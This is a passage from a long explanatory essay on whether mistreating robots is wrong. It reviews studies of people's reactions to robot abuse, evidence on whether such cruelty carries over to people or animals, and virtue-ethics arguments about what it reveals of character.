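| Two-Foot: two legs, roughly human form | Kicked and pushed it over repeatedly | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Unitree: humanoid | Hit, shoved and taunted it | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Viewers reported clearly more anger over the Two-Foot and the Unitree than over the Spider. They also felt guiltier about the Two-Foot than about the Spider, but the difference in guilt between the Unitree and the Spider was not statistically significant. People got angry on the Two-Foot's behalf even though it seemed the eeriest of the three.

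Some viewers thought the Unitree robot's treatment was "akin to torturing an animal". Yang and colleagues attribute this to its "animal-like, four-legged" form, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe it as fully humanoid. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, which is a humanoid. That paper apparently analyses the same 201 people, since their average age, sex breakdown and anger scores match exactly. So the viewers who compared the treatment to animal abuse seem to have watched a humanoid robot.

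The Spider, the only one of the three robots that looked like an animal, made viewers the least angry. One viewer compared its treatment to torturing "a spider or crab for one's amusement", but another assumed that the people in the video were testing how it coped with shorter legs. This result may not apply to robot dogs, because few people are fond of spiders and the videos differed in more than the robots' shapes. People laughed as they kicked the two-legged robots, and the laughter alone could have angered viewers. Still, Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment by Küster and others in which people also thought it more wrong to harm a humanoid robot than an animal-shaped one.

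The 2026 paper also compares people with different moral outlooks. The researchers used a questionnaire to split participants into halves by how much weight they gave to care and fairness, compared with loyalty, authority and purity. They call the half that gave care and fairness more weight the more "progressive" one. People's anger depended on which robot they saw, and their moral outlook made no clear difference to it. The more progressive half was only somewhat more willing to be physically close to the robot they had seen.

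The written answers differed more. Viewers of the Spider, whatever their outlook, mostly called it a machine or property, and many contrasted it sharply with an animal. Among viewers of the two humanlike robots, the less progressive tended to judge the abusers' decency, and about 40 percent of them favoured some legal protection for robots. The more progressive identified more with the robot and often said the law should protect robots if they became sentient. These contrasts depend on how the researchers sorted the comments, so they are less reliable than the anger scores.

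None of the three videos tested how a cry of pain affects people's reactions. Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral student at Radboud University in the Netherlands, came closer to testing this by asking people to shake a robot that sometimes made pitiful noises and sometimes didn't. According to heise online's *Study*, she concludes that people feel guiltier about treating a robot badly if it can simulate distress. That fits the earlier suspicion that beating a robot dog seems worse than beating a plush one because the robot yelps.

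People may also judge others more strictly than they judge themselves. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed participants 16 video clips of somebody abusing either a human or a robot in the same way, and found no significant difference in how moral participants considered the two kinds of abuse. Yet all of Bartneck and Hu's participants were willing to give a robot the maximum shock. Perhaps people watching a video think mainly about what sort of person would do such a thing, whereas a participant with an experimenter beside him can tell himself that he is helping with research.

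### Flinching without believing

Flinching when someone hits a robot dog seems to work in much the same way as fear on a glass floor high above a street. A man standing there may feel his knees weaken although he is certain that the glass will hold. His fear responds to the drop he sees, and his belief about the glass doesn't stop it.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of anthropomorphism, which Yang and colleagues call mindless and mindful. Neither requires people to believe that the thing has feelings. In the mindless kind, eyes, a whimper or an attempt to get away can make people respond to a machine as if it were alive before they have thought about what it is. In the mindful kind, people deliberately treat a thing as a character, as an owner might when she names her Roomba.

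Some people notice that their reaction conflicts with what they think, which is the best evidence that people flinch without this belief. One viewer of the Spider video wrote, "It is morally acceptable, I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." Darling knew exactly what her own Pleo was programmed to do when she urged a friend to hold it up by the tail. When it cried out, she told him to put it down, and both of them began to comfort it.

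Children are different because many of them believe that robots feel. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, 90 children aged 9 to 15 played with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, until an experimenter put it in a closet while it protested that it was scared. Most of the children thought it had feelings, though fewer of the 15-year-olds did. In a small test for the radio programme Radiolab, six children aged about seven or eight held a Barbie doll, a talking furry toy called a Furby, and a live hamster upside down. They held the Barbie until their arms got tired, the Furby for about a minute, and the hamster for about eight seconds. When the hosts asked whether the Furby was really frightened, some children said yes, some said no, and some weren't sure.

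Some adults, too, may half believe that a robot feels. Bartneck and Hu suspect that their students saw the crawling robots as "sort of alive", but they did not measure this. So the experiments show that an adult can flinch without believing that a robot feels, but they don't show that this was true of every adult who flinched.

### From a reaction to a wrong

Flattery relies on findings like these for the first step of his argument, that people have moral reactions to robots they know feel nothing. That step now looks fairly secure. The Hexbug experiment also slightly supports him against Sweeney, who compares pity for robots with pity for characters in films. Compassionate people hesitated significantly longer than others, but people who readily identify with fictional characters did not. They did hesitate somewhat longer, though, as Sweeney would expect, and a larger study might have found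 a significant difference.

The rest of Flattery's argument is about people who repeatedly suppress such reactions until the reactions weaken. None of these experiments tested that, because the participants struck or switched off a robot on a single occasion and the researchers measured what they did and felt at the time.

The experiments don't support the idea that robots themselves have moral status. People's reactions varied with a robot's story, shape and sounds, none of which altered its capacity to suffer. Reading a paragraph about a Hexbug doesn't change the toy, and the Spider was no less able to feel than the Unitree. Defenders of the relational view might reply that a story changes how people relate to a robot, but they would need to explain why that should change what people owe it.

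A moral reaction does not prove that an act is wrong. Many people feel faint or horrified when they watch surgery, though the surgeon is doing nothing wrong. People can also fail to react when they should. For example, some people thought an animal less capable of suffering once they learned that others ate it. Writing a story about a Hexbug would not make smashing it worse, even if the story made people react more strongly.

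Dismissing the reactions altogether would be hasty. People who pitied beaten dogs were right, and philosophers who regarded animals as unfeeling machines were wrong, long before anyone understood a dog's nervous system. People who pity robot animals may also be right before any theory supports them. But later evidence about dogs supported the sympathy, whereas a robot dog's design, as Smids argued, already explains its whimper without any pain.

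This objection counts against the idea that the robot is suffering. It is much weaker against the viewers who said the abusers were behaving badly, since many of them accepted that the robot felt nothing. Their judgement could be right even if every whimper is fake, but it needs a separate argument, because a survey can show only that many people share it.

Unlike the man alone with his robot dog, the people in these experiments were under pressure to hurt the robots. Bartneck's students and the people with the mallet were following instructions and had the excuse that it was for science, and Darling's workshop participants struck a Pleo only when threatened with losing all five. The man picked up the stick without being told to. Going by these results, he probably felt some reluctance at the first yelp, and if he did, he overcame it on his own.

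## Whether cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people or animals

Kant's argument counts against the man who beats the robot dog only if the beating changes him. Flattery knew of no study showing such a change when he wrote in 2023, and nobody seems to have published one since. Studies of chatbots and computer players come closer, by testing how people treat a stranger just after dealing with a machine. Both sides also cite older evidence about animal cruelty, slaughterhouses and video games.

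### What the claim would have to be

"Cruelty to robots makes people cruel" is too vague to test. A man who has just screamed at a robot may be short with his wife for the next ten minutes. That would be a carry-over of a sort, but hardly a serious one. The indirect argument needs something more like this:

An adult who hits a yelping robot dog every week for a year is more likely to hurt a person or an animal in the following year than if he had left the robot alone.

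The claim that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people or animals has many versions, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. The behaviour might be blows or insults, the robot might be a robot dog or a Roomba, and the person might be an adult or a four-year-old. The mistreatment might change how the person acts, or only how they feel when a real dog yelps. Kant's argument about a duty to oneself requires only the change in feeling. Either change might last for minutes or for decades.

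The claim is that cruelty to robots makes a person crueler than he would otherwise have been, not that he is crueler than other people. People who beat robots may well be nastier than people who don't, but perhaps they were nastier before they owned a robot.

### Practice or relief

Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, distinguish two possible effects of behaving badly towards a machine. The behaviour may serve as practice, which leads people to do more of it to other people afterwards, or as relief, which leads them to do less.

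Practising cruelty on robots could make people crueler in several ways. Flattery thinks that people who keep suppressing their pity will come to feel less of it. A simpler explanation is habit, since someone who lashes out whenever his robot annoys him may come to lash out at any person or animal that annoys him, even if he pities his victims as much as ever.

People may also learn that cruelty is acceptable, usually by watching others. Scientific American's *Rude Behavior Spreads Like a Disease* describes the Bobo doll experiment, in which children who saw an adult yell at a doll or hit it with a mallet were abusive towards the doll themselves. But these children copied the abuse on the same doll, while the worry about robots is that abuse will spread to people or animals. Rocking Robots' *When robots are mistreated* reports that customers who see somebody mistreat a service robot tend to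 copy the incivility more when the robot looks less human. If that holds for robot animals, the most lifelike ones may be the least likely to spread incivility. Tae-Shik Gong, the researcher who did the study, told Times Higher Education that mistreatment of robots might lead to mistreatment of human staff, but this was conjecture and not one of his results.

Although no one saw the man beat his robot dog, he might still have taught himself that such behavior was acceptable. Guingrich and Graziano imagine someone who insults a chatbot whenever he is angry and gets only pleasant replies, so he never faces the resentment that would normally teach him to stop.

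The argument for letting people vent their anger on robots is that it is better to hit a robot than a person. The design researcher Michal Luria has built a cushion that vibrates when someone pokes a sharp tool into it, and shakes harder with each added tool until they all fall out. Luria has also proposed a robot duck that a child could take out bad feelings on in a small ceremony. BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* raises the possibility of venting on lifelike robots that writhe and scream, since no living thing gets hurt.

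Guingrich and Graziano doubt Luria's proposal. They cite research on catharsis (the release of pent-up emotion) which suggests that venting aggression does not reduce later aggression and can increase it. This is a fairly good reason for doubt, but it is less useful for arguing that robot dogs in particular should be treated well. If punching a pillow also keeps people angry, then the harm comes from rehearsing the anger, whether or not the target looks like a dog. People would then have the same reason to avoid punching a pillow as to avoid beating a robot dog.

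### Experiments with chatbots and computer players

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 1,261 people. Each participant worked with a partner for two and a half minutes to think up a funny caption for a photo. Some believed the partner was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex, but it was always the language model GPT-4. Everyone then rated a caption ("Im bearly full!") supposedly written by another participant, Taylor.

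People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower marks. The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A person picked at random from this group would judge Taylor more harshly than a person picked from the other group roughly 57 percent of the time. The effect also appeared when participants believed that Taylor would never see the rating. Participants had been more demanding with the AI than with Alex, though not measurably less polite.

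In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) tested cooperation by having 4,171 American participants play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Participants played ten rounds against a preprogrammed partner that the researchers described as either a bot or a person, and then ten rounds with a real person.

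In the second experiment, the odds that someone would cooperate with the real person were 26 percent lower if the earlier partner had been a "bot". The drop was larger in the first experiment, but people who had met a bot in that experiment were also more likely to suspect that their new partner wasn't real. Harrell and Traeger changed how they paired people for the second experiment, and this difference in suspicion disappeared. Participants had felt less empathy for the bot than for the supposed person, which partly explained why they cooperated less with the next partner.

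So dealing with a machine can affect how people treat the next person they meet, at least for a few minutes. This doesn't show that *mistreating* a machine has the same effect, because both teams varied what participants believed about their partner and neither assigned anyone to abuse it. In the cooperation experiments, the drop remained after the researchers controlled for how often each participant had cooperated in the first game, so it was probably not just a habit of betrayal. People whose partner had always cooperated were also more cooperative afterwards than people whose partner had chosen at random, whether they thought the partner was a bot or a person.

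Other experiments are even less favourable to the idea that the danger lies in cruelty to robots. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes five, the first with 195 people, on robots and chatbots that display social and emotional skills. According to *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), such machines make real people seem less human to participants, who then become more tolerant of people being mistreated. If this is right, a lifelike robot could have this effect even on an owner who treated it kindly.

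Gu and colleagues call the spread of habits from machines to people "norm leakage", and their review is probably the best summary of this research. The effects it covers are harsher ratings, less cooperation and less willingness to punish wrongdoers, all of which fall well short of physical violence. They conclude that the evidence mostly concerns short-term effects, and that nobody knows how long these last or how large they are outside the laboratory. They add that some users may practise patience or empathy with AI.

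### Rudeness outside the laboratory

Guingrich and Graziano describe a study that followed 18 families who used voice assistants at home for an average of 58 weeks and analysed recordings of how they spoke to the devices. Children often gave commands in a loud, aggressive tone, and the researchers thought this had carried over to how the children spoke to family and friends. One parent said that if he did not listen, his son would "just start shouting in an aggressive tone", apparently because this worked on Google's device.

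This looks more like habit than lost sympathy, since the boy was repeating what got results. There was no comparison with similar families without a voice assistant, and small boys shouted at their parents before these devices existed. Sweeney cites a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues, which suggested instead that children do not carry ways of talking they have practised with artificial agents into their general conversations with people.

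Adults are rude to chatbots too, though perhaps less often than people might expect. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023 for insults, threats and attempts to bully a chatbot into breaking its rules. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated that 0.9 percent of users' messages mistreated the chatbot. The conversations came from a website where people test and compare models, so the rate may not apply elsewhere, and a few users could account for much of the abuse. Attempts to make the chatbot break its rules came mostly at the start of a conversation, while insults and threats became more common as it went on, which suggests that frustration causes some of the insults and threats. The study did not track how these users later spoke to other people.

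Many people assume that rudeness to robots spreads to how people treat each other. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of people being rude even to a rude robot, mainly because it might affect other people or the rude person himself. This shows how common the belief is but doesn't establish whether it is true. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* reviews the question more sceptically and considers it unclear whether behaviour towards AI assistants affects how people treat each other.

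### Animal cruelty and a misleading correlation

Flattery thinks the best comparison is with people who are cruel to animals. He cites work by Eleonora Gullone as significant support for a link between violence to animals and violence to humans. Many American states have laws on reporting abuse that recognise this link, and Darling cites them as evidence for Kant's view.

Sweeney answers that cruelty to animals is only correlated with violence to people, perhaps because some people are aggressive towards everything. Flattery largely accepts this, acknowledging that the research has neither established nor ruled out that the cruelty causes the violence.

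Robot abuse and harm to people can be strongly correlated even if neither causes the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that a town has 20,000 people, of whom 2,000 have low empathy. Among those 2,000, half abuse robots and 20 percent harm people. Among the other 18,000, 5 percent abuse robots and 1 percent harm people. Suppose also that within each group, people who abuse robots are no more likely than the rest to harm people. Across the whole town, 11 percent of robot abusers would still harm people, compared with about 2 percent of everyone else, because people with low empathy are more likely to do both.

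| Invented group | People | Number who harm people | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, abuse robots | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Low empathy, do not abuse robots | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Everyone else, abuse robots | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Everyone else, do not abuse robots | 17,100 | 171 | 1% |

Of the town's 1,900 robot abusers, 209 harm people, which is 11 percent. Of the other 18,100 residents, 371 do, or about 2 percent. Robot abusers are therefore more than five times as likely to harm people. But if the town got rid of all its robots, the same 580 residents would still harm people.

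A researcher could discover this by measuring everyone's empathy accurately and comparing people within each group. But if her questionnaire missed a random half of the low-empathy people, she would group them with everyone else. In that larger group, 7.8 percent of the robot abusers would harm people, compared with 1.5 percent of the rest, and she might conclude that robot abuse was dangerous even after "controlling for empathy". Empathy is also only one possible common cause. A violent childhood home or heavy drinking could make someone cruel to both animals and people.

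Flattery thinks that even if an underlying trait explains both kinds of violence, continued abuse of animals plausibly strengthens or entrenches that trait, and abuse of robots might do the same. He may be right, but this is another causal claim and needs its own evidence.

Proof that cruelty to animals makes people violent would not show that cruelty to robots does too. A robot dog resembles a real dog in important ways, since it has a body, it yelps, and its owner hits it with his own hands. But the owner knows it feels nothing, and Sweeney doubts whether hitting such a thing has the same effect.

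### Slaughterhouses and video games

At least one study weakens Johnson and Verdicchio's point that farmers and slaughterhouse workers are not known for violence. Simon Coghlan and his colleagues cite a 2013 comparison of farmers and meatworkers by Richards, Signal and Taylor, which suggests that slaughterhouse workers are more aggressive towards people and have less empathy for animals. Coghlan and his colleagues also say that the matter is unsettled. The job may harden people, or people who are already hard may be more likely to take it and stay.

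Slaughterhouse workers kill animals regularly, as Flattery's premise requires, and may kill more in a week than most people will hit in a lifetime. But they do it for a wage, by a set procedure and with society's permission. In this they are more like an engineer who kicks a robot to test its balance than a person who beats one at home.

Violent video games are the most studied comparison. The American Psychological Association's 2020 resolution, which Flattery quotes, reports that playing them is associated with more aggressive behaviour, feelings and thoughts, and with less empathy. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson has long disputed such conclusions. Flattery also cites a 2019 study by Dowsett and Jackson that found no link with aggression, and he accepts that nobody has conclusively linked the games to real-world violence.

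Some of this disagreement is about what counts as aggression. In one common laboratory test, participants who have just played a game choose how unpleasant a blast of noise to give a supposed opponent. An increase in noise is a real finding, but it is much less serious than assault. Researchers can't let participants assault someone, and Flattery points out that this makes any link with violence hard to discover.

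Cruelty to robots is in one way more like video game violence than like cruelty to animals, because people know that the victims feel nothing. Most players seem to keep the game separate from the rest of their lives. BBC Science Focus gives the example of someone who plays Grand Theft Auto but does not try to run people over in the parking lot at work. But game characters have no bodies, and people respond readily to physical things that move as if alive, even a stick moving at random. A robot dog has a body, as an animal does, but feels nothing, like a game character, and nobody knows which of these matters more to whether cruelty carries over to people or animals. If the body matters more, the research on cruelty to animals is the better guide, but cause and effect are hardest to separate in that research.

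### Children and real animals

In a 2019 paper mainly about robot animals, Coghlan and his colleagues find weaknesses in both Darling's use of Kant and Johnson and Verdicchio's reply. They conclude that there is "some reason" to think social robots could make people kinder or crueller, especially by affecting children's moral development and people's responses to real animals. The University of Melbourne's *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, a popular article on the same question, says it is hard to predict whether and how robots might change people.

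The argument that cruelty to robots leads to real cruelty is fairly strong for children, although there is little direct evidence. Sweeney's objection depends on people firmly believing that robots feel nothing, and many children do not. Guingrich and Graziano cite an analysis of families with a Google Home speaker in which children aged five to seven thought that the device had feelings and intentions. A child who believes this and hits a robot anyway is practising something much closer to real cruelty than someone who is sure the robot feels nothing. Children are also still learning whom they may hit, partly through play.

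Cruelty to robot animals could plausibly affect how people treat real ones, because the two situations are so alike. A toddler who squeezes a robot kitten to make it squeal gets an amusing noise for doing what would hurt a live kitten. Adults may also find it harder to keep a robot dog separate in their minds from a real dog than from a person. Most people have firm rules against hitting other people, but their rules about animals are looser and vary from one animal to another, so a habit of mistreating robots may spread more easily to animals. None of the chatbot experiments measured how participants treated animals afterwards.

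By the same reasoning, robots could also have good effects. A robot kitten that purred when stroked gently and went limp when squeezed might teach a toddler to be gentle before the family got a real kitten.

One objection to the claim that cruelty to robots carries over to people or animals is that children have always been rough with toys. The preschoolers in the Aibo study were often rough with the stuffed dog, and few parents would have taken this as a sign that their child might hurt a real dog. Defenders of the claim have to explain why a robot is different. Their most likely answer is that a robot yelps, but by that reasoning they should also worry about rough play with a toy that says "ouch".

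Some children abuse robots. Improbable Research's *Little kids versus slightly bigger robots* (2015) quotes a Japanese study in which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed children who had bullied a robot by repeatedly blocking its path and using abusive language. The problem was common enough that engineers tried making robots avoid people under 1.4 metres tall, with some success.

Some adults also mistreat robots. *Too good to be true* (2024) compared how people treated a small humanoid robot and a human, both offering free gifts. Twenty-one people stole cookies from the robot. Nine touched it uninvited, and eight of those repeatedly pressed its power button. When it said "Do not touch me", two people hurried away, but most were amused and touched it more. Nobody did anything like this to the human.

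That contrast supports Nozick, since people who were happy to take advantage of a robot apparently still distinguished robots from humans. But the researchers saw each person only briefly and did not find out what they did afterwards. Most research on robot abuse doesn't cover this either, because it looks for the causes of abuse. For example, Ouellette (2025), in *From Fiction to Friction*, reports that people were more aggressive towards food delivery robots described in dehumanising terms, but did not study how the abuse affected the abusers.

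On present evidence, Flattery's first premise is a reasonable worry about young children but little more than a guess about adults. The man with the robot dog is an adult who knows he is hitting a robot, and he did it once, so his case is among the least likely to lead to cruelty to people or animals.

### A study that could settle it

A decisive study would have to last for months and assign people at random to treat robots badly or well, so that low empathy, violent childhoods and other differences between people were spread roughly evenly across the groups. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a similar study already done with chatbots, in which researchers assigned people to daily sessions of at least five minutes and gave some of them a set topic for each day.

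Suppose adult volunteers were divided into four groups and given a task for five minutes a day over three months. One group would hit a robot dog that yelped and cowered, the second would hit an identical dog that did not react, the third would stroke a robot dog, and the fourth would hit a cushion. If only the people with the yelping dog became harsher, that would strongly support Flattery's account of moral reactions. If the people with the cushion changed just as much, the cause would be the hitting itself.

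The researchers would assess every participant before the study, straight after it and a year later. They could record reactions to the sound of a real dog in pain, ask relatives about each participant's temper without telling them which group he was in, and watch him handle a live dog under supervision.

To have an 80 percent chance of finding an effect as large as the one on caption ratings, the study would need about 270 people in each group. Detecting a change in violence would take far more people, because violence is rare. If 1 percent of people would normally hurt somebody in a year and hitting the robot raised this to 1.5 percent (both figures are invented), the study would need roughly 7,700 people in each group. It would also need thousands of robot dogs, which is one reason psychologists measure blasts of noise instead of violence.

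The ethical problem is more serious than the expense. If the hypothesis is true, the study would make some participants crueller, and they could harm people and animals who never agreed to take part. An ethics committee should not let researchers assign five-year-olds to beat a robot puppy for three months. It might accept the risk with adults if the sessions were short and the researchers stopped at the first sign of harm, but those precautions would also make a lasting effect harder to find.

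Researchers could partly answer the question more safely by trying to reduce cruelty. They could find owners who already hit their robots and give a randomly chosen half a software update that makes the robot shut down when hit. If those owners became gentler with their families and pets than the others, hitting the robots had probably been doing some harm.

Researchers could test in a single session whether seeing someone abuse a robot teaches people that cruelty is acceptable. IEEE Spectrum's *Can robots keep humans from abusing other robots?* describes an experiment in which an actor posing as a participant called a small robot stupid, shook it and threw it across a table in front of real participants. Researchers could repeat this with adults and then observe how they treated a clumsy human partner.

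For children, the most researchers could ethically do is spend several years following families who choose to buy robot animals. They would need to measure each child's empathy, and any violence at home, before the robot arrived. Even then, a child who hit the robot and later hit the cat might have done both because of some other problem that nobody measured.

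## Cruelty to robots as a sign of bad character

In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2020) writes, "Viciousness towards robots is real viciousness." He thinks people can criticise the man with the robot dog without predicting what he will do next. The beating could show that he is cruel even if it doesn't change him and he never hurts a person or an animal.

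### Kicking Spot

In February 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video of Spot, its four-legged robot. In two scenes, a man kicks Spot hard in the side to show how well it keeps its balance, and the robot lurches and recovers. The video had about 20 million views when Sparrow wrote about it. Many viewers commented that they felt sorry for the robot or that the kicks were cruel.

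Sparrow shares this reaction but knows that not everyone does, so he describes three more cases. In the first, a man buys a lifelike robot dog in order to abuse it. It flinches, cowers and cries out as he beats it with growing rage, until he "kills" it with a baseball bat. In the second, a man owns a white robot butler and a black one. He is polite to the white one but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. In the third, your former partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it, and you never find out.

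The butlers are probably his best example. The only difference between them is their colour, so it is hard to explain the owner's behaviour except by his attitude to black people. The other cases are less clear. The man with the bat may have an awful temper without being cruel, and the former partner's robot represents a real person, who might herself have a complaint.

Sparrow explains these judgements with virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that starts from what sort of person someone should be, rather than what they should do. On this view, a person's character includes feelings and fantasies as well as actions. A kind person is glad to hear about other people's kindness, and wants to help even when she can't. Similarly, someone who enjoys "torturing" a robot has some of the feelings that make a person cruel, whatever he does afterwards.

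Sparrow allows that cruelty to robots may carry over to people. He thinks that what people enjoy in fantasy very likely affects how they behave, and points out that companies spend a lot of money on advertising for this reason. But people have argued for decades about whether violent films and games have such effects, and he thinks the case of robots will not persuade those who doubt it.

### Causing, exercising and revealing a vice

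Suppose a clerk adds a false taxi fare to his expenses. If he was honest before and now gets used to cheating, the false claim has helped to cause a vice. Submitting the claim is also dishonest, so he exercises the vice when he does it. If his manager finds the claim, it reveals the vice to her. It might be revealed just as well if she found that he had searched online for blank receipts, although the search cheated nobody.

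Kant's duty to oneself and Flattery's argument both concern the effects of cruelty to robots, whereas Sparrow's argument concerns the disposition that such cruelty exercises and reveals. Sparrow says that cruelty to a robot "expresses and evidences a cruel disposition". This combines the claim that the cruelty exercises a cruel disposition with the claim that it is evidence of one, and the two claims need different support.

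Cruelty to robots can be good evidence of a vice even when it causes no harm. In the invented town described earlier, beating robots made nobody more violent. But 53 percent of the people who abused robots (1,000 of 1,900) had low empathy, compared with 10 percent of the whole town. Someone choosing a babysitter there would have good reason to avoid robot abusers, though she would misjudge many of them, since the other 900 had normal empathy.

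A single beating is weaker evidence of bad character than a habit. In *Robots, rape, and representation*, Sparrow (2017) says that character shows itself only over long periods, so people should judge it by what someone tends to do and not by isolated incidents. He writes mostly about sexual violence against humanlike robots, and he particularly criticizes people who enjoy such acts and repeat them.

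Some viewers of robot abuse in Yang and colleagues' study also distinguished these ideas, though in different terms. One thought that anyone who wants to treat a robot badly probably wants to treat people badly too, which makes the abuse a warning sign. Another wrote that bullying something that "cannot fight back is a moral failing", which is an objection to the bullying itself, whether or not it predicts how the bully will behave later.

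### *Sympathy for Dolores*

Sparrow's argument needs some reason to think that a man's treatment of a robot dog involves the same traits as his treatment of a real one. He might be brutal to machines and gentle with everything alive. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, try to supply the reason. (Dolores is a robot in the television series *Westworld*, in which visitors to a theme park abuse lifelike machines.)

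They think social robots differ from cars and other machines because the robots seem to recognise their users. A robot dog that runs to the door appears to know its owner and to be pleased that he is home, and he responds with habits he has learned from living with people and animals. So when he mistreats the robot, his behaviour reflects his social character and not just his attitude to equipment. They don't think robots have rights, or that anyone can harm a robot in the way a person can harm a dog.

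Cappuccio and colleagues say that robot abuse is blameworthy both because it reveals a moral defect and because it encourages vice in the abuser and in others. They explain this encouragement mostly in terms of power. A robot obeys its owner without judging him, which may give him an unearned sense of authority. They suspect that he will come to expect the same service from everyone else, but admit that the evidence for this prediction is sparse.

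One objection is that a wise person would know the robot is a machine and see that it calls for no compassion. Aristotle thought every virtue required practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for and how to achieve it. Cappuccio and colleagues answer that much of moral character consists of habits that operate before people have time to reflect. People cannot easily switch off compassion for one sort of object, and training themselves to do so might damage it.

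They even say that knowing the thing is a robot makes no moral difference. This seems too strong, and one of their own examples counts against it. They imagine a worker who dismantles old robots or kicks new ones to test their stability, and who comes to see them as just machines. They do not blame the worker for feeling no empathy, because the job requires detachment and the worker never had a social relationship with the robots. This implies that how someone understands what he is kicking does make a moral difference.

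They contrast the worker with a child whose parents can no longer afford to maintain her robot dog. The parents should be careful about how they take it away from her, and might hold a small funeral. In both cases a robot is lost or damaged, but the people involved feel very differently about it. Cappuccio and colleagues conclude that no general rule can determine in advance when destroying a social robot is vicious. That makes their theory difficult to apply, but any theory based on judging people by their motives will have this difficulty.

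### Whether cruelty needs a victim

If cruelty means making someone suffer, nobody can be cruel to a robot dog, and Sparrow has misdescribed what the man did. Mayes, in *Naturalizing Cruelty*, quotes a definition of this kind from the researcher Victor Nell, who defines cruelty as deliberately inflicting pain on other living creatures. Other definitions focus on the cruel person. Barrozo (2015), in *Cruelty in Criminal Law*, finds four conceptions of cruelty in legal sources, some centred on the agent and some on the victim, and says that people permanently dispute the concept's boundaries. A dictionary therefore won't settle whether someone can be cruel to a robot, but examples can show what each definition implies.

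Suppose a man sees what he takes to be a dog asleep on a porch and kicks it because he wants to hear it yelp. It turns out to be a robot. He has hurt nothing, but he is surely as cruel as he would have been if the dog had been real. So someone can be cruel without causing real suffering, though there may be no victim without it.

This fits the common philosophical view that cruelty is mainly a trait of people and only secondarily of their actions. *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for Its Own Sake* (2022) defines it as a disposition to take delight in inflicting suffering on others. A man alone on an island could still have that disposition. Mayes, who wants a definition that scientists can use, proposes "a creature's disposition to be rewarded by the perception of injury". He adds that a false perception can also be rewarding, so his definition covers the man on the porch.

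Mayes's definition of cruelty does not clearly cover the man alone with his robot dog, who knows that he is not hurting anything, because for Mayes, perceiving an injury means believing it is real. He leaves open whether someone who enjoys injuries in films or in his imagination is cruel, and thinks the answer should depend on how such images affect the brain. Sparrow's argument needs a broader definition, under which a person can be cruel for delighting in only the appearance of suffering.

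Whether kicking a robot is cruel depends largely on how cruelty is defined. Suppose four people give Spot, the robot dog, the same kick. An engineer wants to know whether it will stay upright. A bully knows that it feels nothing but loves to see it stagger. A small child thinks the robot is hurt and laughs. An actor is playing a thug in a film.

| Person kicking Spot | Cruel if cruelty needs real suffering? | Cruel if it needs believed suffering? | Cruel if delight in apparent suffering is enough? |
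|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | No | No | No |
| Bully | No | No | Yes |
| Child who thinks Spot is hurt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Actor | No | No | No |

A vet who gives an injection may expect the animal to suffer, but that doesn't make her cruel, so cruelty takes more than believing that something will suffer. The child counts as cruel because she enjoys what she takes to be pain, though few people would hold it against a four-year-old. Another child might kick Spot because she enjoys the funny way its legs move. The engineer and the actor have other aims, and if the actor enjoys himself, he presumably enjoys acting well.

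Many definitions of cruelty, including the one Mayes quotes from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, also cover indifference to suffering. Sparrow cannot simply extend this to apparent suffering, because the engineer is indifferent to Spot's stagger, with good reason. Someone who feels nothing when a robot yelps may be callous, or may just remember that it is a robot. Indifference to a robot is therefore poor evidence of bad character, and the argument is much stronger against people who enjoy its apparent pain.

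The bully can still say that he is only playing, like the actor. One way to test this is to ask what he would do if he became convinced that Spot could feel. If he would stop in horror, his fun depended on nobody being hurt. Audiences laugh when a clown falls off a ladder and stop when they realise he has broken his leg, and nobody thinks the laughter was cruel. If the bully would carry on, or enjoy himself more, he is cruel by almost any definition that doesn't require a victim.

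Sparrow might not excuse the first sort of bully. He has some sympathy for the idea that fantasy lies inside a "magic circle" where ordinary moral criticism does not apply, since art and literature would be hard to defend otherwise. But people do condemn racist pictures, and someone who chuckles over them in private seems to have something wrong with him, even if he treats everybody fairly. The comparison supports Sparrow only up to a point, because racist pictures are about real people and enjoying them usually involves contempt for those people, whereas someone who enjoys making a robot yelp may have no ill will towards dogs.

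Robot abuse may also fail to reveal the cruellest people. Mayes describes two brothers, Seth and Cyrus, who both love doing things that hurt others. Seth enjoys himself most when he doesn't think about his victims' suffering, and feels bad if his mother makes him think about it. Cyrus wouldn't bother if his victims didn't suffer. He would presumably find a robot dog dull, since he would know that it felt nothing. Seth might love it, because there would be no suffering for his mother to remind him of. And someone who took out violent urges on a robot to spare a dog would be showing some concern for dogs. Cappuccio and colleagues make a similar allowance for a person who abuses robots in a supervised programme meant to help him overcome violent tendencies.

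### Evidence of a fault and doing wrong

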